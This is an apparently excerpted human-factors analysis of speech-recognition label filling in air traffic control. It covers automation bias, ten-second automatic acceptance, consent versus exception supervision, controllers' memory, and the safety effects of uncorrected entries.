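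Preventing harm from an error is probably worth far more than 46 seconds for an altitude that a monitoring tool relies on, but it may be worth nothing for an arrival route that the controller never looks at. Judging only by the number of missed errors would treat both cases alike.

Some of the laboratory results fit this account. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people caught failures efficiently when they had nothing else to do, and it is reasonable to monitor less closely when other tasks need attention. Skitka's students, who relied on the aid, scored higher with it than without it. Students who classify doubtful blood cells as harmless when only 10% are cancerous will also be right more often, although a doctor would not want them to treat both kinds of mistake as equally bad.

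Other results are harder to explain as good use of attention. Skitka's students did not keep the marker on its target significantly more accurately when they had the aid, as they should have if relying on it had freed attention for other work, and they did not find the task easier. In the 1993 experiment, the participants whose automation had constant reliability included people for whom it was consistently poor. These people had good reason to check often, and a rational account would not predict that constant reliability in itself makes people worse at detecting failures.

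To distinguish bias from sensible allocation of attention, researchers would have to measure how much controllers check under different conditions. A controller who allocates attention well should check more when the software makes more errors, when an error would do more harm and when the traffic leaves time for it. If checking stays low when all three change, or when a glance would take almost no effort, bias is the better explanation. The label-filling trials did not deliberately vary the error rate or the stakes, and they did not record where controllers looked.

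The Vienna results allow only a rough test of whether controllers concentrate on the errors that matter most for safety. Based on the estimates of failed recognitions and remaining errors for each cell, controllers fixed about a quarter of the heading errors, two thirds of the altitude errors and 85% of the speed errors. The low figure for headings fits their usual practice of leaving many headings out. If they were concentrating on safety, it is harder to explain why they fixed a larger share of speed errors than of altitude errors. The estimates are too uncertain to settle this, particularly for speed.

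A choice that makes sense for one controller can also be bad for the control room. The controller knows what they told the pilot, so they may lose little by leaving a wrong altitude on the label. The colleague who takes over the aircraft did not hear the clearance and has more reason to rely on the label.

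## Automatic acceptance after a timeout

In the Vienna trial, the software accepted any value that the controller had left alone for ten seconds. This rule saves controllers a click on every correct entry, but it lets wrong entries that nobody has looked at into the record. Whether the saved clicks justify that risk depends on how often the software is wrong and on how controllers behave when they know that doing nothing counts as approval.

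### Where the ten seconds came from

The software originally rejected a recognised command if the controller did not click to accept or reject it within 20 seconds. Helmke and colleagues used this rule in preliminary trials in July and September 2015, before the main Düsseldorf trial. Most of the controllers asked for automatic acceptance instead, because the software made so few errors. In the main trial that November and December, the software therefore accepted untouched commands after 20 seconds.

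The request was reasonable, since a rule that mostly discards correct entries creates a lot of unnecessary work. But it was only a preference, and Helmke and colleagues report no error counts from the preliminary trials, so the change's effect on the labels is unknown.

Ahrenhold and colleagues write that they based the ten seconds in Vienna on two earlier papers, but neither has a ten-second limit. The Düsseldorf paper gives 20 seconds. In the paper by Kleinert and colleagues on the Thales display, correct values needed no confirmation, and the only ten-second interval is the time between updates to the software's predictions of likely commands. DLR's tower exercise in Braunschweig also used ten seconds in early 2022, so this may have become the institute's usual setting before the main Vienna trial. Nobody seems to have published a reason for choosing ten seconds.

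Ohneiser and colleagues report that the tower controllers liked the ten-second highlighting and its colours most about the display. This suggests that the timeout rule was comfortable to work with, but not that ten seconds was long enough to catch errors.

Other prototypes had different rules. The last column below shows the number of correct entries for each wrong one, calculated by dividing each recogniser's recognition rate by its error rate.

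| Prototype | What happens to an untouched entry | Time limit | Right entries per wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Düsseldorf, preliminary trials, 2015 | Rejected | 20 seconds | At least 56 (preceding project) |
| Düsseldorf, main trial, 2015 | Accepted | 20 seconds | At least 56 (preceding project) |
| Thales display, 2019 | Stands without confirmation; handovers take effect unless rejected | Not given | 17 at most |
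| Remote tower, Asker, 2021 | Applied unless rejected | Not given | Unknown |
| Three-airport tower, Braunschweig, 2022 | Accepted | 10 seconds | 20 (from recordings) |
| Tower and ground, Rome, 2022 | Accepted | Not given | 13 |
| Frankfurt apron, 2022 | Carried out at once, with later correction | None | 21 |
| Vienna approach, 2022 | Accepted | 10 seconds | 39 |

The time limits were not shorter where the software was more accurate. The Düsseldorf recogniser had the best ratio and gave controllers the most time, while the Frankfurt system acted immediately on the output of a recogniser that was wrong about twice as often as the one in Vienna.

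### Between consent and exception

Researchers who study automation often use a scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed in 1978. It runs from level 1, where the computer offers no help, to level 10, where it decides everything and ignores the human. Cummings and Mitchell's *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* uses the scale to distinguish two ways of supervising a machine. In management by consent (level 5), the computer carries out a suggestion only if the human approves. In management by exception (level 6), it carries out the action unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. At level 7, it acts and then informs the human.

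The preliminary Düsseldorf rule was management by consent with a deadline. The Vienna rule was management by exception, although the label also had a check mark, so controllers could use it as a consent system by clicking on every entry. The timeout applied only to the entries they left alone. The Frankfurt system was at level 7 because it drew the taxi route first and let the controller correct it afterwards.

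Missing the timeout on a label is less final than missing the chance to veto a physical action. If the controller notices the false 5,000 after a minute, they can still open the menu and enter 4,000. However, the purple colour that marked the value as new disappears after ten seconds. In the Braunschweig tower system, the air traffic control system also accepted the command at that moment. The timeout therefore controls both how long an entry stands out and when it becomes official, and there is no obvious reason why the same duration should suit both.

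### What the rule gains when nobody touches an entry

Suppose a controller gives 100 commands that belong in a label and never touches the entries. At the Vienna rates, the software shows 92.5 of them correctly, gets 2.4 wrong and shows nothing for the other 5.1.

| Rule | Right in the record | Wrong | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Acceptance after a timeout | 92.5 | 2.4 | 5.1 |

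Let W be the harm from a wrong value that stays in the label, and M the harm from a missing one. The timeout does better when

2.4 × W + 5.1 × M < 100 × M

which simplifies to W < 39.5 × M. The timeout records 38.5 correct values for each wrong one. The threshold is slightly higher than 38.5 because each wrong value takes the place of an entry that would have been missing under consent.

A wrong entry is unlikely to be 39 times as harmful as a missing one, because a missing entry usually leaves an old value behind. An outdated 6,000 feet on the Air Serbia label misleads anyone who reads it, just as a false 5,000 does. A command entered for the wrong aircraft is more harmful, because it makes two labels wrong. Even if such an error were five times as harmful as a missing entry, accepting untouched entries would still be much better than discarding them.

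A consent system doesn't have to discard unconfirmed entries, though. It could leave the purple 4,000 on the label, where the controller could still read it, until somebody clicks on it. Only the tools that wait for a confirmed value would lack it. An unconfirmed entry would then do less harm, so the timeout would have less of an advantage.

### When controllers respond to the rule

The calculation above compares the timeout with a consent system in which nobody ever consents. In a real one, controllers would click on most entries, and having to click might make them look more carefully. Let k be the share of correct entries they confirm. Let s₁ be the share of wrong values that they confirm by mistake under consent, and s₂ the share that survives under the timeout. If controllers fix the other wrong values and notice missed recognitions equally often under both rules, consent does better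 when

2.4 × (s₂ − s₁) × W > 92.5 × (1 − k) × M

The left side is the harm from the extra wrong values that the timeout accepts, and the right side is the harm from correct values that controllers forget to confirm.

In Vienna, roughly 47% of the wrong values seem to have gone uncorrected. Nobody has measured the same share under consent. The table shows how harmful a wrong entry would have to be for consent to be the better choice if having to click reduced that share to 20%.

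| Correct entries that controllers confirm | Consent is better if a wrong entry is more harmful than a missing one by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 80% | 29 |
| 90% | 14 |
| 95% | 7 |
| 99% | 1.4 |

The result depends heavily on how reliably controllers click to confirm. Controllers in Düsseldorf left out roughly 7% to 12% of entries when they could use only the mouse. Clicking a check mark is easier than choosing a value from a menu, so they would probably confirm more than 90% of correct entries. That makes consent a serious alternative for commands where a wrong value is much worse than a missing one, but not the better rule for every command.

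The assumed drop from 47% to 20% may also be optimistic. If almost every entry is right, people can start clicking out of habit without reading the number. Consent would then let through as many wrong values as the timeout and also lose some correct ones. In Vienna, one click on the check mark accepted all the new values on the label, so a controller who had checked only the altitude could also approve a wrong heading.

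On the other hand, requiring consent could help with missed recognitions, which a timeout can't fix because there is no value to accept. A controller who expects to click after every call may notice when there is nothing to click. In Vienna, controllers seem to have fixed about 55% of missed commands. If the habit of clicking raised this to 80%, about 1.3 fewer entries per 100 commands would be missing, which is more than the 0.9 lost if controllers forgot to confirm 1% of the correct entries.

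Clicking also takes time. Helmke and colleagues report that controllers handling the whole Düsseldorf approach spent about 30% of their time entering and confirming values when they had only the mouse, and 10%, or six minutes an hour, when they had speech recognition. Six minutes seems a lot for correcting a recogniser that was right more than 95% of the time. Some controllers may have confirmed many entries by hand, as they would in a consent system, although the software would have accepted them after 20 seconds.

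The timeout could also lead controllers to check less. A controller who knows that a correct entry needs no action has one less reason to look at the label, and people tend to check reliable automation less often anyway. If controllers stopped checking altogether, all 2.4 wrong values per 100 commands would go uncorrected, instead of about 1.1. Controllers would probably also stop noticing missing entries, which are twice as common as wrong values.

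### Which entries stay untouched

Untouched entries are not a random sample of what the software displays, because a controller who sees the false 5,000 will usually correct it. If controllers fix 53% of wrong values, as they seem to have done in Vienna, and never click on correct ones, the timeout accepts about 82 correct values for each wrong one instead of 38.5.

The ratio of correct to wrong values among untouched entries gets worse if controllers do click on correct entries. If they confirm 80 of the 92.5 correct entries and fix 1.3 of the 2.4 wrong ones, 12.5 correct and 1.1 wrong values remain, or about 11 to one. The more reliably a controller confirms correct entries, the more likely an untouched entry is to be wrong, so accepting it automatically is riskier than the software's overall accuracy suggests.

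When the callsign is wrong, the value appears on another aircraft's label, where the controller may not be looking. Wrong callsigns are therefore probably more common among unseen entries than among entries in general, and the timeout accepts them like any others.

The odds that a value is correct also differ between types of command. In the Vienna runs with speech recognition, the software recognised 95% of altitudes but only 74% of descent rates. Overall, about a third of its failures were wrong values, and the rest were missing ones. If that share were the same for every type, the software would produce 59 correct altitudes for each wrong one, but only nine correct descent rates for each wrong one. The second figure is very rough because there were only 64 descent rates. A single ten-second rule applies the same limit to the whole label, even though some values are more likely to be wrong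 and a wrong altitude can do more harm than a wrong arrival route. The Frankfurt developers considered asking for approval only where an error would be dangerous.

### What an untouched entry says about checking

If the log has no click on the Air Serbia label, the controller may have read the value and agreed with it, been busy with another aircraft, misread 5,000 as 4,000, or noticed the error and decided it didn't matter. The log is the same in all four cases, and so is the label once the value has turned light green.

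An accurate record doesn't show that the controller checked it, either. About 97.5% of the values that the Vienna software displayed were right before anyone checked them. If errors occurred independently, about 60% of runs of 20 displayed values would contain no errors. After such a run, the log and labels of a controller who never looked at the values would look just like those of one who checked them all.

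Automatic acceptance matters most to people who weren't there when the controller spoke. A colleague who takes over the flight can't tell whether anyone has verified the altitude. An investigator who finds "accepted" in the log can conclude only that nobody intervened. Developers who use accepted values to train the next version of the software would be training it on some of the current version's mistakes.

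A click is better evidence than no response that the controller checked the value, because it shows that they at least attended to that label. It doesn't prove that they compared the number with what they had said. A system with a timeout should at least record whether each value was accepted by the controller or automatically. Showing this difference on the label would also help the next controller, but it would add another colour to a crowded screen.

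### Shorter and longer timeouts

The controller has ten seconds to check the value, but may be listening or talking for all of them. Suppose they finish the Air Serbia call at second 0 and the value appears at second 2, the longest delay that the design requirements normally allow. The pilot reads back the clearance until second 7, when the controller starts an eight-second call to another flight. The software accepts the Air Serbia value at second 12, in the middle of that call.

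They could still have glanced at the label during the next call, but they would have had to compare a number on the screen with a remembered one while hearing or saying different numbers. In heavy traffic in Vienna, the radio was in use 70% of the time, so calls this close together can't have been rare.

One remedy is to pause the timer while the controller is transmitting. In the example, the value would then stay purple until second 20, five seconds after the second call ends. The software already detects when the controller presses the transmit button, so this would be easy to build. The pause would not help if the controller used those five seconds to plan the next turn.

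When the clock starts also matters. If a display shows commands while the controller is still speaking, much of the ten seconds for the first value in a long call could pass before the call ends. A designer also has to choose between one clock for the whole label and one for each value. If the controller gives the Air Serbia flight a heading eight seconds after the altitude appeared, a shared clock could restart and give the controller more time to check both. With separate clocks, the controller would have only two seconds left to check the altitude.

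A much longer timeout has its own costs. In the Vienna runs with speech recognition, the software displayed about 7.2 values a minute. If controllers clicked on none of them, the number of purple values on the screen at any moment would average:

| Time limit | Purple values on the screen |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1.2 |
| 20 seconds | 2.4 |
| 60 seconds | 7.2 |

Purple helps the controller find the values to check when there are only one or two, but when there are seven, it mostly shows that the software has been working. The controller's memory of each clearance also fades, so the end of a long window is less useful for checking than the start. If monitoring tools wait until a value is official, a longer timeout delays them too. An aircraft could already be descending through 5,900 feet while a tool still uses 6,000 feet as the aircraft's clearance.

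A very short timeout avoids the delay but removes the cue before the controller can use it. The Frankfurt system acted on a command at once but kept the new taxi route visible on the map, where the controller could notice an error later. A label could likewise pass the altitude to other tools immediately and keep displaying it in purple for longer. The tools would then receive some wrong values before the controller could correct them, so this works best where a brief error does little harm.

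### Experiments on consent, exception and time to veto

Most experiments that compare management by consent with management by exception come from drone research, which aims to let one person supervise several aircraft. Cummings and Mitchell summarise two such experiments by Heath Ruff and others, in which participants supervised up to four simulated drones. In 2002, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper found that people performed better and understood the situation better under consent than under manual control or exception. In 2004, Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues found no such difference.

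Cummings and Mitchell point out that both experiments applied one level of automation to everything from flying the drone to managing its mission, so it is hard to tell which task benefited from the human's approval. The results are therefore weak evidence about a system that automates only one small job, such as filling in a label.

In their own experiment, Cummings and Mitchell varied only the software's support for managing the mission. Twelve participants, most of them students or military personnel, each supervised four simulated drones that attacked air defences on a fixed schedule. Three participants used each of four versions of the software. The most automated version armed and fired the weapons itself, but showed a box up to 30 seconds before each action so that the participant could veto it.

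Participants needed the veto when a text message cancelled a target. If they missed the message or did not connect it with the box on the screen, the software destroyed the target anyway. As with the label timeout, doing nothing let the error through. The participants' task was harder than checking a label because they had to combine information from two places, whereas the controller has just spoken the correct value.

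Participants destroyed eight cancelled targets, seven of them in the sessions with many unexpected events. Those who had only a veto best understood what was currently happening, but they made more of these errors than participants with the two intermediate versions. Cummings and Mitchell see this as a sign of automation bias. The evidence is thin, because the difference between versions was not statistically significant and participants with the most basic version also made more errors than those with the intermediate versions. The basic version only listed the schedule in a table, so these participants had no automatic firing to rely on.

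The experiment also can't show how long a veto period should be, because everyone with the veto had the same limit. The simulation ran about four times faster than real time, and it isn't clear whether the 30 seconds were in real or simulated time. The experiment didn't include a true consent version, in which the software proposes each shot and waits for approval. The closest version suggested changes to the schedule and produced the worst performance when many unexpected events occurred. Cummings and Mitchell attribute this mainly to participants repeatedly asking to postpone their targets, which has no counterpart in label filling.

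*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) gives a more general reason not to expect too much from management by exception. It models how many drones one operator can handle, taking into account the time drones spend waiting for attention. Management by exception should remove much of this waiting, because the drones don't need approval for every action. Even so, including the waiting time lowered the predicted number of drones by 36%, because operators lose track of the situation and take time to notice that a drone needs attention. Radar labels don't queue for attention in the same way, but a controller also has to notice that something is wrong before vetoing it.

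No published trial of speech recognition in air traffic control seems to have varied the timeout or compared automatic acceptance with required confirmation. The Düsseldorf developers changed the rule between two sets of trials because controllers asked them to, but they did not compare the errors that remained under each rule.

Such a trial would not have to be very large. The Vienna software produced about six wrong values in each 35-minute run. If controllers caught 53% of wrong values under one rule and 80% under another, researchers would need about 45 wrong values under each rule, or seven runs per rule, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Errors by the same controller are not independent, so a real trial would need more runs than that. The Vienna study had 24 runs with speech recognition, all with the same ten-second rule.

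## Forgetting inputs and forgetting what was said

After clearing the Air Serbia flight to 4,000 feet, a controller can forget to enter 4,000 in the label, or forget having said 4,000. Speech recognition should make forgotten entries rarer, because the software enters most clearances automatically. But it could also make controllers more likely to forget what they said, because they usually no longer enter the number themselves after saying it.

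Psychologists distinguish prospective memory, which is remembering to do something later, from retrospective memory, which is remembering what happened. Forgetting to make an input is a failure of the first kind, and it can happen while the second still works. In 1991 a tower controller at Los Angeles told a small airliner to wait on a runway, turned to other traffic, and then cleared a Boeing 737 to land on the same runway. She could almost certainly have said what she planned to do with the waiting aircraft if someone had asked, but nothing prompted her to think of it at the right moment.

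### Why people drop intended actions

Interruptions are a common cause of such failures. People often forget to return to the task they left, and when they do return they are slower and make more errors, according to *Examining the cognitive processes underlying resumption costs in task-interruption contexts*.

*Prospective Memory Performance in Simulated Air Traffic Control* (Wilson, Strickland and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways in which people remember a postponed action. They can keep the intention in mind and watch for the right moment, which takes attention, or rely on something in front of them to remind them. The researchers analysed results from 70 students who had learned to use a simplified simulator. The students accepted aircraft into a sector, handed off those leaving it, and prevented conflicts. In each five-minute trial, a message told them to hand off one particular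 aircraft with an arrow key instead of the usual H key, and they had to remember this for 37, 77 or 117 seconds.

The longer the delay, the more often students pressed H out of habit. Remembering the instruction also made them worse at preventing conflicts. They prevented 88% of the conflicts outside the delay but only 82% of those that overlapped with it. *Applying Psychological Science to Examine Prospective Memory in Simulated Air Traffic Control*, a review by Shayne Loft, who also worked on the student experiment, describes the same kind of effect in other studies. If software makes entries that controllers would otherwise have to remember, it may therefore free some of their attention as well as prevent forgetting.

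A 27-second interruption, during which the students managed a different sector, did not make them forget the special handoff more often. An earlier pair of experiments, reported in *Remembering to execute deferred tasks in simulated air traffic control* (Wilson, Farrell and colleagues, 2018), did find an effect of interruptions when participants had to remember to return to a conflict and resolve it. They failed to do so more often when the interruption was another air traffic task than when the screen went blank. Special handoffs were again unaffected, possibly because every aircraft flashes when it is due for handoff, whereas nothing prompted participants to return to the conflict.

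In *Prospective Memory in Dynamic Environments*, Stone, Dismukes and Remington (2001) used a task that resembles some of a controller's work. People forgot more instructions when they had more aircraft to direct. Increasing the delay from one minute to three or five made no difference, which may mean that most of the forgetting happens early. People also forgot more when they had to repeat speech aloud while they worked, presumably because they could no longer rehearse the instruction. Controllers are in a similar position whenever they talk or listen on the radio, as they do most of the time in heavy traffic.

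Manual entry avoids most of these problems if the controller makes the entry while speaking or immediately afterwards. A controller who waits until after the next call has to remember the entry through a delay and an interruption that also involves callsigns and numbers. Licensed controllers would probably forget less often than the students in the experiments, who had to follow an arbitrary rule after about 40 minutes of training. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what causes forgetting than of how often it happens at work.

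*Effect of task interruption on the situation awareness of air traffic controllers* cites incident reports, interviews and simulations that all show controllers forgetting postponed actions. *Development and application of a human error identification tool* (Shorrock and Kirwan, 2002) presents a method for classifying controllers' mental errors, which analysts can apply to past incidents or use to predict errors with new equipment. But incident reports are a poor way to count forgotten label entries, because most of these lapses lead to no incident and may go unnoticed, even by the controller.

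### When no value appears

With manual entry, saying the clearance is the cue to enter it, and the two actions become a habit. Speech recognition software breaks this link because the controller now waits for a value to appear and has to make an entry only if none does. The display therefore gives a prompt only when the software has worked.

The wait also makes the controller postpone an action that would otherwise be immediate. By the time the controller can tell that no value is coming, the pilot is reading back the clearance, and another aircraft may call right after.

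This seems to have mattered in the Vienna trial. When controllers made entries by hand, they left out about 10% of the expected entries, many of them deliberately. When the software missed a command, they seem to have left out the entry about 45% of the time. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the count of missing entries includes some cases where the software had displayed a wrong value, and some of the missing entries belonged in a normally hidden line of the label.

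Altitudes give a clearer comparison, because they were always visible and controllers had little reason to skip them. Controllers working by hand left out 62 of 1,950 altitudes, or 3%. With the software, 19 altitudes were missing. The software failed on about 99 altitude commands, missing perhaps 66 and getting the rest wrong. Controllers therefore left between 19% and 29% of these failures unrepaired, depending on how many of the 19 came from wrong values. An altitude that needed a manual entry was at least six times as likely to be left out when the software should have entered it.

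Controllers using the software still forgot far fewer entries in total, because it left so few for them to make. Let m be the share of commands the software misses, g the chance that the controller fails to fill the resulting gap, and h the chance that a controller working by hand leaves out an entry. The software reduces missing entries if

m × g < h

In Vienna, m was 5.1%, g about 45% and h about 10%, so 2.3% of entries were missing with the software, compared with 10% without it. With these values of g and h, the software would lose this advantage if it missed more than 22% of commands. The revised count left out entries that Vienna controllers had good reason not to make. On that count, g was about 40% and h 6%, which lowers the limit to 15%.

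The software in the Rome tower exercise missed about 30% of commands, well above either limit. But controllers who often have to fill gaps probably get better at noticing them, so g should fall as m rises.

### The dispute over paper strips

The question of whether controllers remember a clearance better when they write it down goes back to the generation effect, the finding that people remember what they produce themselves better than what they read. Norman Slamecka and Peter Graf described it in 1978. For example, people who saw "rapid" and the letter "f" and had to come up with "fast" remembered "fast" better than people who had read both words.

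When the FAA planned to replace paper flight strips with electronic displays, the psychologist David Hopkin warned that controllers might remember less about the traffic. Controllers wrote their clearances on the strips, kept the strips in order and pushed one out of line to remind themselves of a problem. Hopkin thought this work helped them remember the traffic without trying, according to *How Controllers Compensate for the Lack of Flight Progress Strips* (Albright, Truitt and colleagues, 1996). He expected a controller who had moved a strip to remember why, because they had decided to move it. If a computer did the same work, the information would still be on the display, but the controller might not remember it.

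The opposing argument was that keeping the strips up to date takes time and attention that controllers could spend on the traffic. Hopkin himself had argued in 1980 that forgetting can be as important a skill as remembering, since the information changes so often. For example, a controller who has cleared the Air Serbia flight to 4,000 feet no longer needs to remember the earlier figure of 6,000.

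Vortac, Edwards and colleagues (1994) tested the warning in *Automation and Cognition in Air Traffic Control*. Their 20 participants were instructors at the FAA's academy and fully qualified controllers. Ten worked with normal strips, on which they made an average of 127 marks in one scenario. The other ten had strips with only four of the usual 31 pieces of information. The researchers glued the holders together and did not let these controllers write on or touch the strips. These restrictions were deliberately harsher than the automation the FAA was planning.

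The researchers stopped a scenario after sixteen minutes, had the controllers turn away from the radar and asked them to mark every aircraft on a map. They also asked for details of each flight. Then they let the controllers see the radar again and asked them to predict each aircraft's path over the next ten minutes.

| Measure | Normal strips | Restricted strips |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft placed on the map with the right callsign | 30% | 44% |
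| Aircraft placed on the map, ignoring callsigns | 63% | 75% |
| Later turns that the controller had drawn in advance | 52% (14 of 27) | 80% (16 of 20) |
| Average time to answer a telephone call | 23.1 seconds | 27.7 seconds |

The differences in recall and in answering the telephone could be due to chance, but the recall results are weak evidence against Hopkin's prediction. To test prospective memory, the researchers had pilots make three requests before entering the controller's airspace, so the controller had to postpone the answer. Controllers with restricted strips remembered to grant significantly more of these requests.

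Vortac and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that controllers who did not have to maintain strips had less work and could think further ahead. However, these controllers did not answer the telephone faster, which they should have done if they had more attention to spare. Controllers with normal strips made more turns that they had not drawn in advance, but this might mean either that they planned worse or that they were quicker to notice when a turn was needed. In another scenario, controllers with restricted strips had about one more route change left to make at the end.

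With ten controllers in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate loss of memory. It also did not test whether controllers remembered their own clearances. They had to recall the altitude at which the flight had entered the sector. For commercial flights still on the radar, they got this right 38% of the time with normal strips and 42% with restricted ones.

Albright and colleagues removed the strips altogether. Twenty controllers at the Atlanta en-route centre worked one 25-minute scenario with strips and another with only a notepad. Performance and perceived workload did not differ. Without strips, controllers spent more time looking at the radar, called up more flight plans on the computer and took longer to grant pilots' requests. The slower responses seem to conflict with the earlier result, but most of the delay may have come from looking up information that the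 strips would have shown. The earlier experiment was a better test of memory because controllers had to wait before they could grant a request.

Francis Durso, one of the three psychologists who published jointly as "O. U. Vortac", later questioned how far these results apply to real work. In *When and Why Do Controllers Mark Flight Progress Strips* (2001), Durso, Batsakes and colleagues point out that the earlier studies used short simulations, which may not have included the situations where marking matters. They asked experienced controllers to watch about 220 hours of live traffic at five US centres, then interviewed the people who had marked the strips.

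At three of the centres, 84% of the 186 controllers interviewed said that a particular mark or action had helped them and didn't just satisfy the rules. Controllers at the other two said the same about 155 of 210 marks. For the most frequent and important marks, which mostly recorded clearances, they rated the benefits for memory and for communication with colleagues highest.

These answers do not show that the act of writing improves memory. One statement the controllers rated was that a mark let them look up "information I would have otherwise had to remember". Any record provides that benefit, whoever makes it, including a correctly filled radar label. The generation effect would be a benefit that remains when the controller can't see the record, and the interviews did not cover that.

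### What the controller still produces

In the strip experiments, controllers continued to speak their clearances. The group with restricted strips gave about 53 commands, compared with 58 in the other group, but the difference could be due to chance. Controllers also speak their clearances when labels are filled. A controller who decides on 4,000 feet, puts the instruction into words and says it aloud has already generated it. The question is whether entering the clearance as well adds anything, not how producing a clearance compares with merely reading one.

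Choosing 4,000 from a menu might help the controller remember it, because the controller has to recall the number a few seconds after saying it, and recalling something usually strengthens the memory. A controller who checks a purple value only has to read it. Vortac and colleagues cite an experiment by Lansdale, Simpson and Stroud in which people filed items with a label for finding them again. They remembered the items better when they had composed the label themselves than when the computer had supplied it. However, composing a label involves thinking about what the item means, whereas a controller who enters an altitude only repeats a decision already made.

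A careful check could have the same benefit as manual entry, because a controller who recalls "four thousand" before comparing it with the label has recalled the number as often as one who enters it. The pilot's readback also repeats the number. Controllers who don't check lose the extra practice of recalling it, and they are also the most likely to leave a wrong value on the label.

### Watching and doing

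People who watch a machine work may understand the situation less well than people who do the work. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris had people make navigation decisions with the help of an expert system. When the system failed, people who had relied on more automation took longer to decide and had understood the situation less well. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively working with information to passively receiving it.

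Metzger and Parasuraman (2001) found a similar effect in *The Role of the Air Traffic Controller in Future Air Traffic Management*. Air traffic controllers were worse at detecting conflicts when they only monitored the traffic than when they controlled it themselves.

Label filling automates much less than this. The controller still plans the sequence of arrivals, decides on every clearance and gives it by voice, so there is no obvious reason for them to lose track of the traffic. They are passive only in keeping the record, so they might know where the Air Serbia flight is going but not what its label says. A general test of how well controllers understand the traffic could miss this.

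### What controllers said about forgetting

The most direct evidence on forgetting comes from a questionnaire in the Vienna trial. After each run, controllers rated six statements about their awareness of the situation on a seven-point scale from "never" to "always". The third statement was that in the previous run "there was a risk of forgetting something important", with entering spoken commands into the labels given as an example (Ahrenhold and colleagues, appendix).

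| Statement | Change with the software | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of forgetting something important, medium traffic | −0.58 | 0.2% |
| Risk of forgetting something important, heavy traffic | −0.42 | 9.5% |
| Risk of forgetting something important, both | −0.49 | 0.5% |
| Had to search for an item of information, both | −0.39 | 5.5% |
| Effort to recall necessary information, both | −0.14 | 28.5% |

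A negative number means an improvement. The last row comes from a separate questionnaire on mental workload, also with seven points.

The controllers thus felt less at risk of forgetting with the software, by about half a step on the scale. The result is fairly strong for a single question, with a two-sided p-value of 1%, but correcting for the questionnaire's six statements would raise that to about 6%. The improvement was also no larger in heavy traffic, which is slightly surprising because controllers then have more to forget, although the difference between the two traffic levels may be chance.

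The example in the statement would naturally lead controllers to think of forgotten entries. The software had just taken over the task of making those entries, so controllers could be expected to report a lower risk. The result is consistent with the lower number of missing entries but provides almost no evidence about whether controllers remembered their clearances. The question about the effort of recalling information measures this more directly. The answers show no sign that recall became harder with the software, but no clear improvement either.

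*Safety Aspects of Supporting Apron Controllers with Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding* includes the same statement about forgetting in its questionnaire for the Frankfurt trial. Repeating the question with other controllers can show whether they feel the same way, but as a measure of memory it has the same weakness.

A controller who never noticed that an altitude was missing can't report the omission and has no reason to think the run was risky. Controllers also knew when they were using the software, and most liked it, which could have improved their ratings in general. A controller who can see the cleared altitude on every label also doesn't find out how many of those altitudes they could have recalled without looking.

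### What a recall test would add

A simulator trial could measure memory directly by stopping the traffic without warning, hiding the labels and asking the controller for the last altitude, heading and speed they gave each aircraft. The test should show each aircraft's position and callsign, because controllers in the strip experiment could place most aircraft on the map but often could not name them. Without callsigns, the test would partly measure memory for names. Researchers could run the trial with and without speech recognition and compare the answers with a transcript of what the controller said.

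Aircraft with wrong labels would be the most informative. Suppose the controller said 4,000, the software put 5,000 in the label and nobody corrected it. A controller who answers 4,000 remembers the clearance and probably hasn't looked at the label or hasn't taken in the number. One who answers 5,000 may have replaced their own memory with the software's mistake. One who doesn't know can't check the label from memory. All three cases count as the same uncorrected error in the label-filling trials.

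Such a test would fit into a trial of the size DLR has already run. With 24 runs in each condition, as in Vienna, stopping each run twice and asking about six aircraft each time would give 288 answers per condition. If the answers were independent, that would be about enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in correct answers from 80% to 70%. Answers from the same controller would not be independent, so the trial would need somewhat more. The Vienna controllers left only about nine errors per run, most of them missing entries, so wrong labels would be too rare to study this way unless the researchers planted some.

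Stopping the traffic to test memory can disturb the rest of the run, and controllers who expect a test may rehearse their clearances. A lower score would also not prove that the software is harmful, because people often stop memorising what they can easily look up, and a controller who relies on a correct label may be no worse off. To find out whether weaker memory matters, the researchers would have to compare how many planted errors controllers notice a minute or two after the call, when they can no longer rely on having just spoken.

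## What an uncorrected entry does, and how safety assessments treat it

The crew follows the spoken clearance, so the false 5,000 on the Air Serbia label becomes dangerous only if a person or tool relies on it later. The European safety assessment of label filling concluded that such errors have no immediate effect on safety, partly because the assessors expected monitoring tools to catch what controllers miss. However, some of those tools may use the same wrong label.

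### Where a wrong altitude goes

The first person likely to rely on the label is the controller who gave the clearance. Suppose that half a minute after the call, with Air Serbia still above 5,000 feet, the controller wants to send an Austrian flight to 4,000 feet in the same area. They won't do that if they remember the Air Serbia clearance. But if they go by the label, they will think Air Serbia is stopping at 5,000, which would leave the usual 1,000 feet between the two aircraft. They will then clear the Austrian flight to 4,000, and both aircraft will be heading for the same altitude.

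During a descent, the error can mislead someone for longer if the recorded altitude is too low than if it is too high. At 1,500 feet per minute, the Air Serbia aircraft descends through 5,000 feet after 40 seconds, and the label is then visibly wrong. If the software had recorded 3,000 feet instead of 4,000, nothing would look odd until the aircraft levelled off at 4,000.

A controller who takes over the flight did not hear the clearance. Pilots who change frequency during a descent should report the altitude they are descending to, so the new controller can compare "descending four thousand" with the label. This check is useful, but the new controller may already have planned around the 5,000 in the label before the pilot calls.

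Tools that predict arrival times can also use the entries. An aircraft flying at 180 knots covers ten nautical miles in 200 seconds. If the label shows 220 knots, a tool that relies on it predicts about 164 seconds. The 36-second error is large compared with the average of 86 seconds between arrivals in the busier Vienna scenario, although a tool that also uses the aircraft's measured speed would soon correct it.

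A wrong entry may cause another recognition error. The component that predicts likely commands can receive earlier clearances as an input, according to SESAR Joint Undertaking's *D4.1.020 PJ10-W2-96 ASR TS/IRS for TRL6* (2023), the human performance report of the project that included the Vienna trial. If the software records 2,000 feet instead of 4,000 and the controller later says "descend three thousand", the software might discard the command because 3,000 feet is above the last recorded clearance.

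### False alerts and missing alerts

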